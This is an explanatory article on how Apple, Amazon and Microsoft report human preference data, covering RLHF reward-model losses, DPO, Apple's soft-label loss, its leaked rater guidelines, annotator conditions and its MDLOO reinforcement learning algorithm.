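# Human preference data in Apple, Amazon Nova and Microsoft Phi model reports

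## What human preference data is and what a model report can say about it

Human preference data records which of an AI model's answers people prefer. Typically a developer shows a paid worker one prompt and two responses, and the worker marks the better one. The developer then trains the model towards the kind of answer people chose. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft train their own language models and publish reports about them. Most of what outsiders can learn about the human labels behind these models comes from those reports.

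### From pretraining to a preference label

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

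In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by other models, and train the model to imitate them. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, needed only about 10,000 such examples. But somebody has to produce every good answer, and people find it much easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. Lambert counts this among the main reasons comparisons work so well.

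A preference comparison, or preference pair, consists of one prompt, two model responses and a label that marks the better one. The person who supplies the label is an annotator, also called a rater, grader or labeler.

In an invented example, a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit because of scuff marks on a wall. Response A gives the usual rule (landlords can charge for damage but not for ordinary wear), warns that the law differs from place to place, and suggests asking for an itemised list. An annotator picks it over Response B, which is warmer and twice as long but says without qualification that the landlord is breaking the law.

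Many labelling forms ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to the other. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the annotator has to favour one response. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale but, as other developers have done, trained only on which response was preferred. Annotators may also grade each response on its own, for truthfulness, for example. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes comparisons as natural for people but less informative than single-response grades, which are harder to collect.

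The label records only that this annotator preferred A to B, not that A is correct. If the developer had paired B with a worse response, the annotator would have preferred B, and training would have pushed the model towards it.

### From the label to the trained model

No set of labels covers everything users will ask, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what annotators would choose. They usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects rewards to choices:

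> P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The further A's reward is above the other response's, the more likely a person is to choose A, and equal rewards give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to every reward leaves it unchanged, so a reward of 1.4 means little by itself.

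Training minimises −log P for the response the annotator chose. Suppose the reward model at first gives 0.9 to the friendly response B and 0.2 to A. The formula then puts A's chance at 33%, and the loss is 1.10. Training on this comparison and thousands of others moves the rewards to, say, 1.4 for A and 0.3 for B. A's chance is now 75% and the loss 0.29. (In its 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple alters this loss so that the strength of a preference counts as well.)

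The reward model can now stand in for the annotator. During reinforcement learning the language model generates responses to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

> the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is a response, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before this stage, typically the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' response probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drift. Developers charge for drift because the reward model is only a stand-in. It is most trustworthy on text like the text annotators saw, and an optimiser with no restraint will find peculiar responses that score well and read badly.

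The penalised reward for a single response is r − β log(π/π₀), where r is its reward and π and π₀ are its probabilities under the current model and the frozen copy. If β is 0.1, a careful answer to the tenant with a reward of 1.4 that is now 20 times as likely as under the frozen copy has a penalty of 0.3, which leaves 1.1. A stranger answer has a reward of 2.0 but is 22,000 times as likely as before, so its penalty is 1.0, which leaves 1.0. The careful answer therefore has the higher penalised reward, despite its lower raw reward.

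Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best-known algorithm for this stage. It estimates how much better or worse each token of a response turned out than expected, and raises or lowers that token's probability accordingly. PPO also clips its updates, which means it stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved past a set margin in the intended direction.

Rejection sampling is a simpler use of the same reward model. The language model generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers to the tenant, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, then trains the model on answers kept this way using ordinary SFT. Lambert ranks rejection sampling among the field's most widely used and worst documented methods.

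Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model altogether, by a piece of algebra. The KL-penalised objective has an exact best solution: each response's old probability, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the total is one. Solving that for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since A and B answer the same prompt, the extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

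> loss = −log σ( β log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)) )

The chosen response (A) should gain more probability than the rejected one (B), relative to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. But the loss doesn't require A itself to become more likely. With β at 0.1, if A's log-probability falls by 2 and B's falls by 12, A's chance under the formula still rises to 73%. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO and a possible reason why reinforcement learning on fresh responses can beat it. Many developers use DPO anyway because it is far easier to run.

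All these methods depend on where the comparisons come from and how old they are. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only comparisons collected beforehand, from online RLHF, in which developers keep collecting them during training. Fresh comparisons help because models differ in their phrasing and their mistakes, so labels on an old model's responses are a poorer guide to a new model's.

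An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares responses in place of a person. As of 2026, Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label less than a cent. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are biased but have little noise. Preference training is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics and code, where no preference labels are needed.

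### What a technical report is

A technical report is a developer's account of its own model, usually covering the design, the training and the test scores. It looks like a scientific paper, but no journal has to accept it, and the developer decides what goes into it. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act impose duties on developers but don't prescribe the report's contents. Companies also publish other documents about their models. For its Nova models, Amazon has a "Public Summary", which AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) evaluates, and a separate transparency report, which appears in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

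Model reports tend to disclose little about preference data. Lambert calls its collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and some of the reasons are commercial. A contract for about half a million dollars is considered small, the default terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data, and leading developers regard human labels as a competitive advantage.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers annually, is the closest thing to a systematic check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Three indicators cover the main sources of human-made data, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Only nine indicators carried over unchanged, so the averages are not directly comparable, but some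 companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The index covers Amazon but not Apple or Microsoft, and it has no indicator specifically for preference comparisons.

### The disclosure checklist

Anyone who wants to judge a company's preference training, or repeat it, needs more detail than the index asks for. The disclosure checklist consists of ten facts:

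1. The number of comparisons. Without it nobody can estimate the cost of a repeat or tell a large effort from a token one. (InstructGPT's reward model used comparisons on 33,000 prompts.)
2. The source of the prompts. Prompts determine the topics on which the model learns what people want, and prompts from real users raise a question of privacy.
3. The models that wrote the responses. Labels are most useful on responses from the model in training or a close relative.
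4. The label scale. A forced choice loses the difference between a narrow win and a rout, which some training methods can use.
5. Who the annotators were. A tenant, a landlord and a housing lawyer might well disagree about A and B.
6. Their instructions. These help a reader separate the annotators' own taste from company policy.
7. Their pay and conditions. Fair treatment matters in itself, and hurried or tired people make worse labels.
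8. How often annotators agreed. Frequent disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict the labels, whether the cause is carelessness or a real difference of opinion.
9. The shares of human and AI labels. An AI judge can pass its own leanings on to the new model, such as a fondness for long answers.
10. Whether the data are released. With the comparisons in hand, outsiders can check much of the rest for themselves.

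The checklist measures what a company discloses about its annotation programme, not how good the programme is. A company may run an excellent programme and publish nothing about it, and leaving pay out of a report is not evidence that the pay was bad.

### The three model families

Apple introduced its foundation models in June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in its operating systems. The 2024 report covers a model with about 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) that runs on the device, and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers. Apple introduced a second generation at its 2025 developer conference and released a technical report on it on 17 July (Apple (2025)). The third generation, which Apple describes as five models custom-built in collaboration with Google, dates from June 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) discussed it in a post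 on 9 June.

Amazon launched its Nova models in December 2024. The first Nova report (Amazon, 2025) covers Pro, Lite and Micro, which produce text, and separate models for images and video. Amazon released the next generation on 2 December 2025, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), and published a separate technical report for it. Microsoft's Phi models are comparatively small language models with openly available weights. Phi-3 appeared in April 2024 and Phi-4 in December 2024, with further Phi-4 models in 2025.

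## Apple's 2024 report: what annotators recorded and how the reward model used it

Apple's annotators recorded much more than which response they preferred, and Apple built its reward model to use the extra information. In its 2024 report, Apple describes each field of the preference label and gives the loss function used to train the reward model on these labels. Most of the detail is in an appendix.

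### The record

Each record has one prompt, two responses and two kinds of label. The annotator picks the preferred response and marks it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. There is no option for a tie, so an annotator who finds the two equally good still has to pick one and mark it as negligibly better.

The annotator also grades each response on its own, which Apple calls single-sided grading. The appendix lists four qualities: instruction following, verbosity, truthfulness and harmlessness. Each grade takes one of three values. For verbosity these are too verbose, too short and just right, and for the rest they are major issue, minor issue and no issue. For the tenant's question about the deposit, an annotator might fill in the record like this:

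| | Response A (careful) | Response B (warm, long, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | no issue | no issue |
| Verbosity | just right | too verbose |
| Truthfulness | no issue | major issue |
| Harmlessness | no issue | minor issue |
| Preference | better | – |

The choice of A alone would not show whether the annotator disliked B for its length or for its mistake. If true answers tend to be shorter, a reward model trained only on such choices could favour short answers even though the annotators were choosing true ones.

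Apple's main text lists the graded qualities inconsistently. It first gives instruction following, safety, factuality and presentation, then three pages later instruction following, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Safety is presumably the same as harmlessness, and factuality the same as truthfulness. Presentation is harder to match with conciseness, since it would normally cover formatting and tone as well as length. Apple may have collected a presentation grade and not trained on it, or it may have used the word loosely. The appendix has the formulas, so it is the better guide to what went into the reward model.

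### One reward and four grades

Apple builds its reward model on a decoder-only transformer, the usual architecture for a language model. The transformer takes a prompt and one response and produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Five small output layers, called heads, use this embedding as input.

One head is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results to get the reward r. The other four heads are small neural networks, one for each graded quality, and each gives a probability for each of the three possible grades. Apple's formula for reinforcement learning uses r as the reward and doesn't include the predicted grades.

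### The soft-label loss

The ordinary loss from the Bradley–Terry formula keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, so no gap is ever wide enough. A pair that the annotator could barely tell apart gets the same treatment as a rout. Apple instead gives each preference level a target probability p and penalises the reward model for missing it in either direction:

> loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d), where d = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

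The target p is 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". If p were 1, the second term would vanish, leaving the ordinary loss. At 0.75, the label counts as if 75 of 100 annotators had chosen this response and 25 the other.

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap d is σ(d) − p, which is zero when σ(d) = p, or d = ln(p / (1 − p)). The loss is lowest at gaps of about 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62 for the four levels. In the earlier worked example, training moved the rewards of the tenant's two answers to 1.4 and 0.3, a gap of 1.1. Apple's loss is lowest at about that gap for a pair marked "slightly better". If the annotator had marked A significantly better, training would have kept widening the gap towards 2.94.

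If the reward model instead puts a gap of 3 on a "slightly better" pair, it predicts that 95% of annotators would make this choice, when the target is 75%. The slope is +0.20, so training narrows the gap. The loss is 0.80, which is higher than both the 0.56 at the best gap and the 0.69 when the two responses are scored equally.

Apple describes the four targets as hyperparameters, or settings developers choose, and gives no reason for their values. A developer could measure them by showing the same pairs to many annotators and counting how often others agree with a "slightly better" verdict, but Apple doesn't report doing this.

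### The Llama 2 margin loss

Apple wasn't the first developer to use the strength of a preference. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of models with openly available weights, Meta had annotators use almost the same four levels, with the lowest worded as "negligibly better/unsure". Meta then subtracted a margin m from the gap:

> loss = −log σ(d − m)

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences. The larger set of margins that Meta tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0. The slope of this loss with respect to the score gap d is σ(d − m) − 1, which is always negative, so training always pushes the gap wider and the margin only affects how strongly.

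The difference is clearest on pairs that already have a gap of 3. In the table, "push" is the slope with its sign reversed. Training widens the gap where push is positive and narrows it where push is negative.

| Preference level | Apple's target p | Gap with the lowest loss | Apple's push at a gap of 3 | Llama 2 margin m | Llama 2 push at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | about 0 | 3 | +0.50 |
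| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | −0.10 | 2 | +0.27 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | −0.20 | 1 | +0.12 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.05 |

Meta found that the margin could make its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart. It also found that margins push reward scores towards the extremes. During reinforcement learning, exaggerated differences between rewards can outweigh the KL penalty and let the language model drift further from its starting point. Apple's loss limits these differences.

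It is hard to judge from outside whether that limit improves the reward model. Apple states that its loss worked better than Meta's margin loss, but gives no figures. The report shows results with and without particular ingredients of its pretraining, its model compression and the adapters that repair compressed models, but it has no such table for the reward model and no accuracy score. Apple also compares its loss only with Meta's, though a comparison with the ordinary loss, which ignores preference strength, would be more useful.

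*Llama 2* does report accuracy scores for held-out helpfulness comparisons. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of pairs in the weakest category. Guessing would get 50%. These figures support trusting weak labels less. Apple's 0.65 for "negligibly better" may be too high, but Meta's figures can't settle this because Apple had different annotators and responses, and a reward model's accuracy is not the same as agreement among people.

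Experiments outside Apple give soft labels some support. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sorted test comparisons into 20 groups by preference strength and found that its training methods gave different results mainly on ambiguous and possibly mislabelled pairs. Soft labels made the reward model learn less from such pairs but didn't help it tell similar responses apart. A margin helped slightly with that, and the paper eventually used one on all its data. These results support the general idea behind Apple's loss but don't show that the loss works better than Meta's.

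Meta soon dropped the margin method it had invented, at about the same time that Apple claimed to have beaten it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta removed the margin because the improvement shrank as the amount of data grew. Lambert notes that using preference strength has not become standard practice.

### The grades as regularization

The single-response grades enter the training through a second term:

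> total loss = soft-label loss + λ · (sum of the grading losses for both responses)

The reward model has eight grading losses, one for each of the four qualities on each of the two responses. Each is a cross-entropy, the −log of the probability that the head gave to the annotator's grade. If the truthfulness head gives "major issue" a probability of 20% for the landlord answer B, the loss is 1.61, and at 80% it falls to 0.22. The formula treats the three grades as separate classes rather than points on a scale, which suits verbosity because "just right" lies between two opposite faults. λ sets the weight of the grades relative to the preference, and Apple doesn't publish its value.

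Regularization means adding terms to the loss that keep a model from fitting its main training data in the wrong way. All five heads use the same embedding. To lower the truthfulness loss on B, the network has to encode in that embedding that B is wrong about the law, and the linear head can then use this information too. Apple's stated intuition is that the grades lead to an embedding that better captures human preferences.

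But nothing in the loss lowers the reward r when the truthfulness head predicts a major issue. The weights in the linear head come from the comparisons, so if annotators tended to choose engaging but false responses over dry, accurate ones, the reward model would learn to score the false responses highly, even though its truthfulness head might be very good at detecting them.

Apple reports that the grades improved the reward model's accuracy, but again gives no figures. Annotators have to supply eight grades for every pair, and Apple evidently found them worth the work, since it used them in the same way for the models in its 2025 report.

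For *Llama 2*, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict and a single model may struggle with both. It also left out every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Apple describes no such filter, and the model in its appendix has a single reward. Whether that reward favors a helpful answer or a cautious one therefore depends heavily on what annotators chose in similar cases and on the instructions they were given.

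### The annotators

Apple writes little about the people who made these choices. It mentions "in-house human labelers" only when discussing supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where their ratings helped to screen the examples. "Trusted vendors", which were outside companies, helped Apple curate adversarial data (prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour) for both SFT and RLHF. It is unclear whether either group made the ordinary comparisons.

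More than 10% of the training data was adversarial or related to safety or sensitive topics. This portion included preference ratings, labels for categories of harm and responses rewritten by annotators. Apple trained on some of it directly and used some as a starting point for synthetic data. Apple doesn't give the total, so readers can't convert the percentage into a number of comparisons. For *Llama 2*, Meta published a count of 1,418,091 comparisons and said that annotators wrote the prompts themselves.

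The workers Apple's report describes in most detail evaluated finished summaries of emails, messages and notifications, marking them good, neutral or poor on five qualities. These full-time graders had a bachelor's degree in a writing-related subject, received special training and had to get consistently good results on internal quality checks. Nothing in the report links them to the comparisons used to train the reward model, so their qualifications are not evidence about the annotators who made those comparisons.

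In Apple's general evaluation, human raters compared its models with competitors' models on 1,393 prompts. Several people graded each pair of responses, and Apple combined their ratings. But Apple doesn't state how many people judged each pair in the training comparisons.

The 2024 report does well on the disclosure checklist for the label scale but poorly for almost everything to do with people. It doesn't say how many comparisons were collected, what annotators were paid or how often they agreed. Apple says it didn't use users' personal data, but it doesn't explain where the prompts for the comparisons came from, and it didn't release the comparisons. It describes working conditions only for red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the faults. They took part voluntarily, with a weekly time limit and access to well-being support. Apple's only statement about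 instructions is that it emphasised its own "values and standards".

### The leaked instructions

Leaks have since revealed more about the instructions. In April 2025, Danny Goodwin's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines*, in Search Engine Land, summarised a confidential 170-page Apple document for vendors, version 3.3, dated 27 January 2025. An anonymous source had supplied it, and Apple had not replied to a request for comment. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) reported that version 3.1, from September 2024, had been on the open web for some time and did not differ greatly from version 3.3. Both versions are later than Apple's 2024 report, so they may differ from the instructions behind its labels.

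Still, the form is very similar. Under the January guidelines, raters grade each response for following instructions, concision, truthfulness and harmfulness, on three-point scales, before comparing the two. They also rate its language and give an overall satisfaction score on a four-point scale. The comparison runs from "much better" to "same", so this version does allow a tie. (Apple's loss could accommodate one. A target of 0.5 puts the lowest loss at a gap of zero.)

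The guidelines also define terms that the 2024 report leaves undefined. According to Search Engine Land, they define truthfulness as covering both facts and context. If the tenant had pasted in the lease and asked what it required, an answer that added correct law from outside the lease could count as untruthful. A reward model trained on such grades would learn to favor a narrower set of statements than all true ones.

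When comparing responses, raters should always rank truthful and harmless ones above misleading or harmful ones, however well written the latter are. Under this rule, A would win in the tenant's case. Raters should also ask which response they would rather receive as the user, which brings in their own taste. The rating software enforces part of the policy by blocking the top satisfaction score for any response the rater has marked as even slightly harmful or not fully truthful, so some of the agreement between the grades and the overall verdict results from this restriction.

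In September 2025 Politico reported on a later revision of the annotators' instructions. It had seen two sets from the Barcelona office of Transperfect, a contractor where about 200 people reportedly annotate data for Apple. One set dated from 2024, and Apple issued the other in March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump's return to office, according to MobileSyrup (2025).

9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* reports that Apple removed sections on intolerance and systemic racism from its annotation guidelines. Apple also added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. The new guidelines gave annotators more detail on how to handle Trump-related issues but didn't change how the model should ultimately treat him.

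AppleInsider considered the story overblown. It noted that a passage on the harm of discrimination had replaced the deleted text, and that marking a topic as controversial means annotators should look closely at the model's responses to it. Mentions of Trump rose from 3 to 11, though the count means little without the context.

The January document's list of harms began with intolerance, which is consistent with part of Politico's account. It also included anything about Apple's brand, news, people and products. If the documents belong to one series, the attention to Apple that Politico noticed in the March version was not entirely new.

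Apple told Politico that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false" and that it updates its topics regularly. Transperfect also denied the claims and said it had received more than 70 updates in a year, none of which changed any policy. 9to5Mac observed that Apple didn't deny the specific edits in its statement. Probably the instructions changed and Apple doesn't regard this as a change of policy. Nobody has published labels from before and after the revision, so it is unknown how much they changed.

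The purpose of the labels is also uncertain. Apple's statement mentions vendors only as evaluators of its models. The January document's title, *Preference Ranking*, and the vendors' role in the 2024 RLHF data suggest that some of this work went into training, but Apple has not confirmed that these rankings were used to train a reward model.

Apple leaves out pay and working conditions, but Luciana (2026) describes them in *This is Capitalism*, drawing on her own job at an outsourcing company in Spain that carries out projects for Apple and on interviews with colleagues. She reports monotonous work, productivity targets that she calls impossible, and pay that differs by language market, which she considers illegal. She also writes that Apple plays outsourcing companies off against one another to get lower prices. Her account is one side of a labour dispute and concerns data work for Apple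 in general. But if the targets for preference ranking are similarly tight, they would affect the labels as well as the workers, because the January guidelines expect a rater to open links, reread earlier turns and check facts before grading either response.

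## Apple's 2024 report: the model committee and the reinforcement learning algorithm

To use a reward model, a developer needs good responses to score and a way to train on the scores. Apple's 2024 report describes two of the company's own methods for doing this. The iterative teaching committee (iTeC) is a cycle of labelling and retraining involving many models at once. MDLOO, short for "Mirror Descent with Leave-One-Out estimation", is the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains some of those models. Apple credits both with significant gains in quality, but gives no measurements of how much either contributed. It publishes the equations for MDLOO but not the settings.

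### The committee cycle

Apple goes through the same steps for each batch of human preference data:

1. It forms a committee from its most promising recent models. These include models trained by SFT, rejection sampling, DPO or its variant IPO, and reinforcement learning, along with the best models from earlier rounds.
2. It samples responses from the committee, and annotators compare them in pairs.
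3. It refreshes the reward model with the new labels.
4. It trains a new set of models, using the same range of methods.
5. It forms a new committee and starts collecting again.

Apple says one of the most important lessons of its RLHF work is to keep collecting comparisons on a diverse set of the best available models. The tenant's question about the deposit suggests why diversity might help. Suppose the reward model overrates warm, confident answers like Response B. Reinforcement learning will soon train the model to produce a lot of them. If annotators saw only that model's responses, they would often be choosing between two warm, wrong answers, and their labels would provide little information about the fault. With an SFT model on the committee, some pairs include both a warm, wrong answer and a careful one. Annotators pick the careful one, and training on their choices corrects the mistake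 in the next reward model.

This partly discloses which models wrote the responses, the third item on the disclosure checklist. But Apple doesn't say how many models were in a committee, how many rounds it ran, or whether the two responses in a pair came from different models. It also doesn't report a run with a single model in place of the committee, so it's hard to separate the benefit of diversity from the benefit of fresh labels.

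### Choosing the best response prompt by prompt

Apple also uses the committee to generate training examples. For each prompt, it samples several responses from every model in the committee, scores them all with the latest reward model, and keeps the best one. This is rejection sampling with several models instead of one. Apple calls it committee distillation (distillation means training one model on the output of another).

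The obvious alternative is to find the best model on the committee and use only its responses. An example with invented rewards shows what that would waste:

| Prompt | Model trained by reinforcement learning | Model trained by rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A maths problem | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| A letter to a landlord | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.20 |

The reinforcement learning model has the higher average reward, but as the only teacher it would supply a good solution and a poor letter. Choosing the best response to each prompt supplies a good version of both, with an average reward of 1.8. This method can never give a lower average than using one model for every prompt, and it helps most when the models are good at different things.

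All of this is measured in reward, though, and the highest-scoring of many responses tends to be one the reward model has overrated. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of this in *Back to Basics*, a study from the AI company Cohere that Apple also drew on for its algorithm. They added random noise to the rewards during training. Rejection sampling suffered much more than reinforcement learning, because it trains only on the top-ranked response and noise easily changes which one that is. Committee distillation therefore needs an accurate reward model.

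Apple reports that online reinforcement learning, DPO and IPO, which all use negative examples, were better at improving reasoning skills such as maths, while rejection sampling was more effective for instruction following and writing. It gives no figures for either claim.

The half about maths has held up fairly well. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared rejection sampling with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a model's better-than-average responses to a prompt more likely and its worse ones less likely. On the same training prompts, GRPO was 10.9 percentage points more accurate on 300 test problems, and the extra responses it had sampled did not explain the gap. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally, but didn't enable it to solve problems that had been entirely out of reach.

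The claim about writing looks weaker. Ahmadian and colleagues compared rejection sampling with leave-one-out reinforcement learning, using four responses per prompt for both. GPT-4 preferred the reinforcement learning model's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries 77.9% of the time, against 73.2% for rejection sampling. On two dialogue tests, reinforcement learning was ahead by only 1.6 and 0.8 points, which is within the noise for 1,000 test prompts. Rejection sampling therefore has no general advantage in writing, though Apple may well have seen different results, since these were small models trained without a committee.

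### One million responses for the on-device model

Apple found that data quality mattered much more than quantity for its larger models, but its smaller models improved enormously when it used more prompts for distillation. Apple trained the final on-device model on more than 1 million responses from the model committee.

That figure counts responses that models wrote and a reward model picked, not the annotators' comparisons, whose number is missing. The annotators influenced the on-device model indirectly. They compared other responses, and the reward model learned from their choices before picking the million. Apple doesn't mention anyone checking the picked responses. It does report that in some domains its models, guided by the reward model, wrote responses as good as or better than those of human annotators, which would make human checking look less urgent. It is also unclear whether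 the on-device model itself went through reinforcement learning or only learned from models that had.

### Leave-one-out advantages

MDLOO scores each response by the penalised reward from the first section, R = r − β log(π/π₀).

PPO treats every token as a separate action, and to judge each one it needs an estimate of the reward to expect at that point. A separate model, called a value network or critic, learns to predict this reward from the unfinished response. Apple treats the whole response as one action and uses no critic. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this fits the task better because the reward model scores only finished responses. Removing the critic also saves memory, since PPO can require four models to be loaded at once: the one being trained, the frozen copy, the reward model and the critic.

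Without a critic, the algorithm needs another way to tell whether a reward is good for a given prompt. The advantage of a response is its penalised reward minus the average that the current model would get on the same prompt. Nobody can average over all possible responses, so Apple samples K of them and estimates the average for each response from the other K − 1:

> advantage of response i = Rᵢ − (sum of the other responses' R) / (K − 1)

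With four responses and penalised rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the calculation goes like this:

| Penalised reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0 | 2 |
| 1 | (2 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0 | (2 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.67 | −0.67 |
| −1 | (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1 | −2 |

Training makes the top two responses more likely and the bottom two less likely, with the strongest push on the best and the worst.

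As in the Bradley–Terry formula, only the differences between rewards for the same prompt matter, which is useful because a reward of 1 may be excellent for a legal question but poor for a birthday message. An older method subtracts a running average of all rewards from training, which would encourage every response to a prompt whose rewards are all high. Apple reports that leave-one-out gave more stable training and better results than either the running average or the raw reward.

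Leaving a response's own reward out of the baseline b keeps the estimate exactly unbiased, as Lambert explains. Subtracting a baseline should reduce the noise in training without changing its average direction. The baseline contributes the average of b · ∇log π(yᵢ) to the update, where ∇log π(yᵢ) is the direction that makes response yᵢ more likely. If b doesn't depend on yᵢ, this equals the average of b times the average of ∇log π(yᵢ), and the second average is zero because the probabilities of all responses add up to one.

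Including the response's own reward in the average would do little harm in practice. The mean of all four rewards is 0.5, and subtracting it gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which are three-quarters of the leave-one-out values. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that a leave-one-out advantage is K/(K − 1) times the difference between the reward and the group mean, where K is the number of responses in the group. As long as K stays the same, the choice only affects the size of the steps.

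GRPO differs more, because it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four nearly tied responses with rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 would then get the same advantages as four with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Under leave-one-out, the nearly tied responses get advantages ten times smaller than the others. Preserving this difference suits Apple's reward model, whose soft-label loss ties the size of a reward gap to how strongly annotators preferred one response. Apple doesn't give this as a reason for choosing leave-one-out.

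### The mirror-descent step

Apple computes the advantages on responses from the model as it stood at the start of an iteration, π_k. As training changes the model, it becomes less like the one that wrote those responses, and the advantages become less trustworthy. PPO handles this by clipping. Apple uses mirror descent policy optimization (MDPO), which Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, developed for reinforcement learning in general. Mirror descent is an optimisation method that repeatedly takes a simple approximation of the objective around the current position and charges for moving away from it. In each iteration, Apple's algorithm seeks to maximise

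> the average advantage of responses from π − γ · KL(π ‖ π_k)

where γ sets the price of moving. (In Apple's printed formula the average is over responses from π_k. That average doesn't depend on the new model at all, so maximising the formula would leave the model where it was. The gradient printed just below it matches the version above, so this is presumably a misprint.)

If the new model could assign any probability to any response, the best solution would multiply each response's probability under π_k by e^(advantage/γ), then rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose the four responses in the example are the only possible ones and each starts at 25%. With γ at 2, their probabilities become 52%, 27%, 14% and 7%. With γ at 10, they change much less, to about 30%, 26%, 23% and 20%. A language model can't adjust each response's probability separately, so the algorithm approximates this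 solution by taking gradient steps.

MDLOO thus has two KL terms. The β term, inside the penalised reward, measures distance from the frozen copy, so it limits how far the model can move over the whole of training. The γ term measures distance from π_k, which Apple replaces at every iteration, so it limits only how fast the model moves.

Neither term can replace the other. With only the γ term, small steps would add up. If the advantages in the example stayed the same, 50 iterations at a γ of 10 would give the best response more than 99% of the probability. The β term prevents this by lowering a response's penalised reward as the response becomes more likely than it was under the frozen copy. Eventually all responses to the prompt have the same penalised reward, so every advantage is zero and training stops changing the probabilities. (The probabilities at that point are the exact solution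 used to derive DPO.) But the β term alone would still allow a few sampled responses to cause a large change in the wrong direction within one iteration.

Tomar and colleagues point out that the γ term has no effect if the algorithm takes only one gradient step per iteration. The new model and π_k are identical at the start of an iteration, so their KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Tomar and colleagues took ten steps per iteration. Apple doesn't give its number of steps or the values of K, β and γ. If Apple took one step per batch, MDLOO would be the same as the simpler leave-one-out algorithm of Ahmadian and colleagues, usually called RLOO.

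With more steps, the KL term and PPO's clipping behave differently. Clipping stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved past the margin, but it doesn't reverse the change, and updates for other tokens can move the probability further. A KL penalty grows with distance and pulls the policy back. The difference could matter for long responses, because if each of 300 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 20 times as likely, although no single token has come near a typical clipping margin.

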